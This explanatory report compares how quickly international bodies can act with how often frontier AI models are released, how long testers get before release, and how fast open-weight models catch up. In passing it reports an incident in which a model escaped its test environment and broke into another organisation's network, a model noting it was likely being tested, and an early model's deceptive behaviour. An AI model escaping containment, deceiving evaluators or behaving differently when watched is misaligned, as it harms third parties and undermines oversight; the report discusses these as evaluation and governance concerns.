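# How fast international bodies can decide, compared with how fast frontier AI models are released

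## What it means to respond in time

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, but people can use and misuse them in almost every country. Governments have therefore begun to discuss AI in international bodies such as the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7 group of industrial democracies. These bodies usually take months or years to reach agreement. The companies release new models every few weeks or months, and outside testers may have only days or weeks with a model before its public release. Whether a body acts in time depends on both the length of its procedure and its aim, because stopping a release, preparing defences and keeping a rule current have different deadlines.

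### Models, findings, incidents and venues

A frontier model is among the most generally capable AI models of its time. Most are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) on its own computers and sells access. The developer can then watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

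A dangerous-capability finding is evidence from testing or use that a model can do serious harm or help someone do it, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed since it began testing. A high test score is not yet a dangerous-capability finding. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such tests should measure how a model changes a credible path to harm, including how many of the missing steps it supplies to an attacker who already has some of the steps. A researcher who led this kind of testing at OpenAI describes it in Lawfare as an "early warning system" for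 catastrophic capabilities.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has already caused harm or a serious breach. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model discovered new software vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. There may still be time to prevent the harm after a finding, but after an incident governments can only contain it and try to prevent the next one.

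A venue is any body, meeting series or channel through which governments could act together. Universal venues, such as the UN General Assembly, give every member state a seat. Clubs, such as the G7 and the OECD, admit a limited group of states. Technical venues bring together specialists, for instance from AI institutes. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A two-state channel connects two governments, such as those of the United States and China.

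### Four steps from a finding to a measure in force

Response time, R, runs from the finding to the day a measure is in force, and it has four parts:

R = notice + meeting + decision + taking effect

In a hypothetical case, testers find that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of water utilities without human help. An international body wants its members to order water companies to take those systems off the public internet.

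Notice is the time the finding takes to reach the international body. The testers repeat the experiment and tell their own government, which removes details that would help an attacker and forwards the rest. This takes 6 days.

The meeting stage is the wait until the members who can act come together. When the body calls a special session, delegates need 15 days to get instructions from their capitals.

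Decision time runs from the opening of talks to the adoption of a text. The body works by consensus, meaning a proposal passes only if no member formally objects. One delegation holds out over the wording, and the talks last 30 days.

The time to take effect runs from a measure's adoption until it binds someone. Each government has to turn the adopted text into a national order, which takes another 30 days.

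R is then 6 + 15 + 30 + 30 = 81 days. Halving the time spent arguing over wording would save only 15 days, so faster debate alone does not make a body fast. The meeting schedule can matter more. If a body meets at fixed intervals and a finding can arrive on any date, the average wait for a meeting is half the interval. A body that meets once a year and cannot call a special session therefore waits six months on average before discussion starts. A failed vote can add a second wait and a second round of talks.

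*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI with a physical body, divides delay similarly, into reporting latency, institutional response time and distributional adjustment time. Reporting latency corresponds roughly to notice. R does not include adjustment time, because R ends on the day the order comes into force, even if no water company has disconnected anything yet.

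### Three deadlines

The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release. A body that wants to stop or delay the release has to finish in the part of the window that remains after testers find a problem. Suppose the testers of the water-utility model have 14 days and make their discovery on day 9, which leaves five days. The body in the example does not receive notice before the release, and its measure comes into force 76 days after the release.

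Spread time, the time until other developers or open-weight models have the same capability, is the deadline for preparing defences. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that once one developer has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reproducing it falls steeply, so trying to restrict it permanently becomes more invasive and less effective. Governments can still use the delay to help critical infrastructure operators rework their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to stockpile protective equipment. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may turn out too short, or the defences too hard to build.

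In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It matched open-weight models with the closed models they equalled and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Alexander Barry reached a similar figure with a different index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general capability, Epoch AI, the research group that published his analysis, measured an average lag of four months from January 2026.

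The July results could not show whether open-weight models would also repeat that spring's jumps, but within months they came close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model released in October, whose weights became open in November, with a closed model released in June. It concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held.

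The 81-day body's order comes into force 76 days after the release. This misses the testing window but falls within the spread time, with 44 days to spare if the spread time is four months (about 120 days) and 134 if it is seven (about 210). The practical work also has to fit within that margin. If the water companies need 60 days to rebuild their connections, the body responds in time on the seven-month estimate but not on the four-month one.

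These lags are also only a proxy for what a defender wants to know. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of holding back open-weight models, distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time a particular group needs to get an adequate substitute, and the date of an actual attack or a working protection. A well-resourced group may find a substitute some other way before any open-weight model appears, while a less skilled one may need months after downloading the model.

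The release interval is the time between one frontier model release and the next, for one company or for all leading companies together. It matters for keeping rules up to date. If the leading companies together release a frontier model every four weeks, nearly three arrive during an 81-day procedure and about 26 during a two-year treaty negotiation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of how rules can become outdated. Under some current rules, the amount of computation used to train a model determines whether it needs extra risk management. Developers have since learned to improve a model's abilities by using more computation while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

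However, a minor update may change nothing that a rule depends on, so the pace of releases tends to overstate how quickly rules become outdated.

### Making a new rule and using a standing power

The body in the example, which took 81 days, had to negotiate its measure from scratch. The same body can act much faster if it has a standing power, meaning authority it can use without negotiating a new mandate.

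Suppose the body's members had agreed a year earlier that the director may order water companies to disconnect as soon as an AI institute confirms a finding, and suppose national law already gives such orders force. The director can then decide in a day without a meeting, and the order binds the companies the next day, so R falls to 6 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 8 days. If the power also covers holding back a release, 8 days is still too slow, because only 5 days are left in the testing window. Notice is the only step still worth shortening. If it takes 2 days instead of 6, R is 4 days and the body meets that deadline too. Once a body has a standing power, its speed depends mostly on who notifies it, what they report and when they report it.

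Governments still have to negotiate a standing power, but they do it earlier, before anyone knows which company or country the power will affect, and some will refuse to sign away a decision in advance. A standing power also covers only what its drafters included. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example from US air-pollution law. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the ozone standard periodically, but in the same statute it tied the requirements for attaining the standard to the existing one, with no allowance for a change. The agency could therefore revise the standard, but the attainment requirements did not change with it.

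One way to reduce this problem is to specify in the rule when its obligations will change. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes doing this with triggers, which are thresholds that regulators can revise. When an indicator crosses a threshold, the obligations change. For frontier models, the indicator could be a test result.

### The pacing problem and an objection to it

Legal scholars call the mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of law the pacing problem. It stems partly from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge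 recommended making decisions that society can correct later and keeping several options open. Marchant and colleagues added that legislatures, agencies and courts had themselves become slower in recent decades, while science sped up. Marchant's remedies include faster rule-making, clauses that make a law expire on a set date, and compulsory periodic reviews. The idea of a pacing problem is now common in writing on AI. Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, apply it to frontier models, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that a slow rule "assumes a world that no longer exists by the time the rule arrives".

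Frontier AI changes both parts of Collingridge's dilemma. Tests before release can reveal some harms while the model is still easy to control, which eases the early shortage of knowledge. Open-weight release makes later control harder, because no government or company can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

It is tempting to go from the pacing problem straight to the conclusion that slow institutions leave the public unprotected. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why that does not follow. They write the mismatch as an inequality:

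τ_capability < τ_response

The left side of the inequality is the typical time between consequential changes to AI systems in use, and the right side is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The inequality can hold without any failure of protection, because existing restrictions may already cover the new case, and deployment can wait until the response is ready. The inequality also doesn't show that capability is outpacing control, since that depends on the size of each change as well as its frequency. Even a widening gap wouldn't settle whether protection is adequate, because it can stay within a safe margin for a while, and a gap that never widens may have been unsafe from the start.

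A law against breaking into computers doesn't need to be amended when an intruder uses a new AI model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts and regulators can also reinterpret a law without waiting for a legislature to amend it, though it predicts that the pacing problem will return as AI systems come to differ markedly from today's. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and regulators that manage serious hazards.

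The objection leaves Sienicki and Sienicki with a narrower concern about repeated lag, where consequential changes keep going into use before anyone has assessed or constrained their effects. They treat whether this happens as a question to investigate case by case. The two ways they describe of avoiding the lag also have conditions. Existing rules help only if their wording still fits, and the thresholds for training computation may no longer fit. A release waits only if the developer chooses to wait or somebody has the power to make it, and one company's decision to wait does not delay its competitors. A long R compared with the release interval is therefore weak evidence of danger. It is stronger evidence when R is long compared with the testing window or spread time of a particular capability that testers have found and no existing measure covers.

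## How often frontier models are released

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the strongest public models, together released a new leading model every three to four weeks between June 2025 and November 2026. Each company released one every two to five months.

### The releases and their dates

The table includes a model if its developer made it available to ordinary customers and presented it as its new best general-purpose model. It leaves out cheaper models, such as Google's Flash line, and models for special purposes, such as coding or images. Most dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's notes for developers. OpenAI's dates are when outside developers could start building on a model, sometimes a day after ChatGPT users got it.

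Two of the November 2026 release dates come from other sources. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had not listed Claude Fable 5.2 by 12 November, but OpenAI was comparing its new model with Fable 5.2 on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026). Fable 5.2 therefore probably came out between those two days.

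| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Leading Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 Jun) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (25 Jul) |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Kimi K2 Thinking (6 Nov), DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 Dec) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), GLM-5 (11 Feb) |
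| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (24 Apr) | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | – | GLM-5.1 (7 Apr), Kimi K2.6 (20 Apr), GLM-5.2 (Jun) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep) | Fable 5.1 (1 Sep) | – | Kimi K3 (16 Jul) |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Fable 5.2 (12–17 Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights 4 Nov) |

The Chinese column lists only some of the releases. Up to April 2026 it uses Epoch AI's published release dates and scores, and the date for Kimi K3 comes from the venture capitalist Tunguz. Many more open-weight models were released. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten new designs from January and February 2026 alone. Google had three more Gemini 4 models on offer by 3 December, but the count omits them because Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* lists them without launch dates.

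### The intervals

| | Days between releases, in order | Median | Whole version numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98, 28, 84, 50, 76, 56, 75 | 75 | 392 |
| Anthropic | 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 72–77 | 63 | 383 |
| Google | 154, 93, 236 | 154 | 329 |
| All three | 49, 2, 53, 45, 5, 6, 17, 56, 14, 14, 42, 8, 34, 12, 30, 54, 2, 40, 30–35, 0–5 | 23.5 | 86 |

OpenAI's seven intervals between releases are 28, 50, 56, 75, 76, 84 and 98 days, so the median is 75 days. Anthropic has eight intervals, and the middle two are 56 and 70 days, so the median is 63 days. This median doesn't depend on the exact release date of Fable 5.2. For the three companies together, the middle two of the 20 intervals are 17 and 30 days, so the median is 23.5 days.

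The combined median depends on which borderline models are counted, because no interval falls between 17 and 30 days. One borderline model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google called its most intelligent model for agentic and coding work in May 2026, although it belongs to the cheaper line and scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's index. Another is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that endoflife.date dates to 5 February 2026. Counting either one would lower the combined median to 17 days. The average is steadier, at about 26 days (518 days divided by 20 intervals).

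Each company's median also depends on which models are counted. Including GPT-5.3-Codex lowers OpenAI's median from 75 days to 56. Google's falls from 154 days to 52 if its main Flash models are included, because Google released four of them between May and September 2026 but no new models in its top line.

Leaving out minor version updates changes the result far more. Only six models remain: Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025, just before the table begins), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each company released a new whole-number version about once a year. Across all three companies, the intervals between releases were 77, 103, 203, 86 and 40 days, with a median of 86. On this count, the hypothetical body that needs 81 days to act roughly keeps pace.

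### Bunching

Releases also come in clusters. Four leading models appeared within 28 days: GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The next one came 56 days later. In September 2026 the three companies released models on three consecutive days: Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd and GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd.

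Suppose a small institute has one team, which needs 14 days to assess each model after its release. If one model came out every 26 days, the team would never fall behind. In the 2025 cluster, it would have started on GPT-5.1 on 13 November and on Gemini 3 Pro on 27 November, nine days after that model's release. It would have started on Opus 4.5 on 11 December, the day GPT-5.2 came out, and finished GPT-5.2 on 8 January. An institute that plans its staffing around the average interval will fall behind when competing companies release models close together.

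### Why a release date is an imperfect clock

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, GPT-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5 (149.7 against 150.0), but GPT-5.2, released 28 days after GPT-5.1, scored 153.7. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.4 points higher than Opus 4.5, which was released 73 days earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared. At that rate, a gain of 5.4 points would take about four and a half months. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring versions overlap, so the true gains may be smaller or larger, but a count of whole version numbers would leave out both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Until someone has tested a minor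 update, it is safer to treat it as a possible change in capability.

Some updates mostly lower the price. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Lower prices can also matter for misuse, because an attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

Companies also have a model's capabilities before the public does, so harm through theft or internal use can begin before the release date. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a scale for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had earlier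 slowed the release to add safety testing, after determining that the model could reach that level. OpenAI's staff could therefore use the model for some time before its release on 3 September, and an intruder could have tried to steal it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed its jump in hacking ability in April 2026, but ordinary customers didn't get a model of the same class, Fable 5, until June.

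Developers now release many models in stages. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and promised general access in the following weeks. In tests on Chromium and Firefox browser code, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Although OpenAI concluded that the model was below the critical level, it chose a phased release because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. GPT-6 Astra also went to selected organisations first and to paying customers some days later.

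Even on the public release date, customers may not get all of a model's capabilities. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers questions on certain sensitive topics instead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, for approved security work, 63 days after GPT-6 Astra. Google restricts a version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive cybersecurity to approved users, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. One model can have separate release dates for partners, for the public and for its strongest capabilities.

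A model's public release date is sometimes debatable. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, 84 days before the stable version in the table. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026 while it was still a preview, so a count of stable versions would miss it. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on 1 July. Counting Fable 5 from July would only change Anthropic's median from 63 days to 59.

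### How long open-weight models take to catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of spread time, roughly two to six months for several flagship open-weight models. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the Kimi model's weights on 4 November 2026. The gap was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model.

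By 3 December, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. The 64-day figure better measures how long the capability took to spread. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

Other methods give somewhat longer lags:

| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag |
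|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, major open-weight releases since 2024 | about 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch's index for cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag grew, however, from about three months in October 2025, as listed in *Open-weight models*, to about four in May 2026. Two estimates from different periods are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

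The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because open-weight developers tune their models more closely to public tests, though the two sets of benchmarks may also measure different skills. If the private tests measure the lag more accurately, governments have more time than Raschka's figures suggest.

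Some capabilities also spread to the same model sooner than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days on general ability but by about five months at hacking, according to AISI's comparison with Claude Mythos 5. For general capability, four months is a reasonable planning figure, with two months as the fast case. For cyberattacks, the estimates from AISI and Epoch support four to seven months. The measure from the 81-day procedure came into force 76 days after the release, which would be 12 days too late in a case as fast as Kimi's.

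An open-weight model can also be dangerous without matching the frontier. Epoch researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the model behind Barry's estimate, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

### What could lengthen the intervals

Safety work has already delayed releases, including that of GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A delay at one company has a limited effect on the combined pace. If Anthropic had released nothing during the period the table covers, OpenAI and Google would still have released a new leading model at a median interval of 50 days.

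Losing access to advanced chips could slow the Chinese developers' releases. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to work with Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 came out 170 days apart.

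If Moonshot slowed down, spread time could lengthen, giving governments longer to prepare defences, although the American companies would release models as often as before. How much time governments would gain depends on the other open-weight developers. On 3 December Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was, but another Chinese developer could make up part of that difference. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, led open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index in October.

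## How long testers have before a release

Outside testers usually get between a few days and a few weeks with a frontier model before its release. Since June 2026, US policy has allowed the federal government up to 30 days if the developer agrees. Developers rarely publish when testers got access, so the exact length is known for only a few testing periods.

### Windows on record

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with o3, a reasoning model it was about to release. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, wrote at the launch of o3 that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short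 time and with only simple software for using tools.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing published with the model, gives dates for one outside tester. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and hidden goals in models, received an early version on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access. Apollo found that the model often remarked that it was probably in a test, which makes its good behaviour there weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Settling the question would have taken substantial further experiments, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment.

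The US government had longer with GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source, that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, at least 27 days after that work began. Officials may have had the model itself for only part of that time.

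| Model | Tester | Time before public release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside testers | 6 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Some outside testers | Less than 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | 12 days |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | US government | At least 27 days of contact, possibly less of access |

Some testing also runs across several models. The UK's AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, more than two months before GPT-5 came out, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). This gives testers a head start because they already know the safeguards when a new model arrives.

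The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was cutting tests short to release sooner. By 2026 OpenAI was instead delaying or staging some releases, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6. This change has helped governments more than it has helped independent groups. Apollo's 12 days came almost ten months after the newspaper's report.

### What fills a window

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so testers often need access to a version with weaker safeguards. Developers frequently supply one to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Classified tests also need a secure place to run the model.

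The testers then connect the model to their tasks and tools. Mistakes here can make a model look weaker than it is, for example if it fails a hacking task because a tool did not start. Running the tests is often the quickest part, since many short tasks can run at the same time. Long tasks take more time, and testers have to repeat them because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

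Experts have to assess the results before anyone reports a finding. A biologist judges whether a laboratory procedure would work, and a security specialist judges whether an attack would succeed outside the test network. If the problem is real, the developer changes the model or its safeguards and the testers repeat their tests. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of its deceptive behaviour, and Anthropic trained the model further before release. Results from an early version may therefore not hold for the released version.

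CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. Those flaws were in the software around the model. A dangerous ability in the model itself is harder to remove, and the developer may have to retrain the model or build new filters.

A few days are enough for automated question sets, short hacking tasks and a comparison with the previous version. Sustained attempts to get around safeguards take weeks, as do long simulated attacks repeated often enough to give a reliable success rate. The slowest check is a trial of whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Organisers must recruit two groups, train them and wait for them to finish, which can take months if the task involves laboratory work. A short window therefore favours tests of what a model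 can do alone over tests of how much it helps people.

### How much time a finding leaves

Suppose testers spend 2 days getting access, 3 setting up, 4 running tests and 5 on expert review, so they confirm a dangerous-capability finding on day 14. If the window is 21 days, that leaves 7 days for the developer to repair the model, the government to judge the risk and any international body to act. A 5-day repair followed by a 4-day retest would run 2 days past the release date.

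If testers get 7 days before a release, they are still testing when the model comes out and confirm the finding a week later. If they get 30 days, they confirm it 16 days before release. The table adds the two hypothetical bodies from the water-utility case, one that needs 81 days to negotiate a measure and one that needs 8 because it has a standing power.

| Testing window | Time left on day 14 | Measure in force after 8 days | Measure in force after 81 days |
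|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 15 days after release | 88 days after release |
| 21 days | 7 days | 1 day after release | 74 days after release |
| 30 days | 16 days | 8 days before release | 65 days after release |

Testing takes 14 days, so a 21-day window leaves 7 days to act on the results, and a 30-day window leaves 16. Extending the window from 21 days to 30 lengthens it by less than half but more than doubles the time to respond. If a developer cuts a 21-day window by a week, the testers can still finish, but no time is left to act on what they found before the release.

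All of these windows are far too short to help the 81-day body, which would need at least 95 days. The White House considered a window of about that length in May 2026 but dropped the idea.

### Executive Order 14409

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 May that a draft executive order would set up a voluntary framework for developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. President Trump was due to sign a draft the next day but rejected it a few hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

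On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

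Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers five still complies with the framework. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public release. For GPT-5.6, 14 days passed between Axios' report of the limited launch and general availability. If a similar stage followed a full 30-day review, the public would get the model on day 44. A finding confirmed on day 14 would then leave 30 days before the public release, instead of the 16 it would leave if the release came right after the review. However, partners would already have been using the model since day 30.

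The order does not explain what officials should do with the 30 days. It provides for a classified process to measure a model's hacking ability, but the purpose is to help the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the order covers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order states no other evaluative purpose for the window and gives NIST only a consultative role. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but ordinary at hacking could fall outside it.

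The administration finished the framework in August and kept it private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it barred companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

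Most of what is public about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about White House meetings. According to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) from 4 August, they said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Open-weight models therefore get no review period. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. Testing a nearly final model makes the results more relevant to the version customers will use, but leaves less time to change it if testers find a problem.

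Government reviews began before the framework existed. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration worked closely with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6 and that Google gave the administration early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. The reviews also covered more than technical testing. OpenAI executives told WIRED for *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that the company sent the government a list of customers it wanted to give access to GPT-5.6 and received feedback on the list. Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims licensing.

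The 30-day period is harder to assess since August. Neither the framework nor the access dates have been published, so outsiders cannot see whether a model got 30 days, 5 or none. A full review of Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, would have had to start on 2 August, two days before officials went through the framework with the companies. Staffing could also become a problem when reviews overlap. If GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had each received a 30-day review before release, all four reviews would have been running at the same time from 11 November 2025, when the GPT-5.2 review would have begun, to 13 November, when GPT-5.1 came out.

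### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI has separate agreements with individual developers. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*). On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Meta was still outside the voluntary reviews in late June, when the White House publicly urged it to join (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

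The agreements have a clearer purpose than the executive order. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, with experts from other agencies taking part and some of the work done in classified settings. NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased advanced models. If all of them came after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month.

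That total shows regular access, but not how long each evaluation lasted or whether CAISI finished before the release. NIST's announcement sets no minimum number of days for testing. It also mentions no power to delay a model and describes the improvements that follow from testing as voluntary, so a developer could respond to a worrying result by fixing the model, releasing it later or changing nothing.

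How the agreements fit with the order is also unsettled. In August, Tanner and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the order's 30 days would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. If CAISI begins testing at the start of the 30 days, its 14 days of work leave 16 days for a response. If a separate group of officials first has to decide whether the model is covered, and CAISI starts only on day 10, it finishes on day 24, which leaves 6 days.

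### Who can extend a window

Under voluntary access, the developer sets the release date, chooses when testers get the model and can move either date after a finding. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its latest frontier model. Its chief executive said he could extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). No outside tester could have ordered that delay, and none can prevent Anthropic from ending it.

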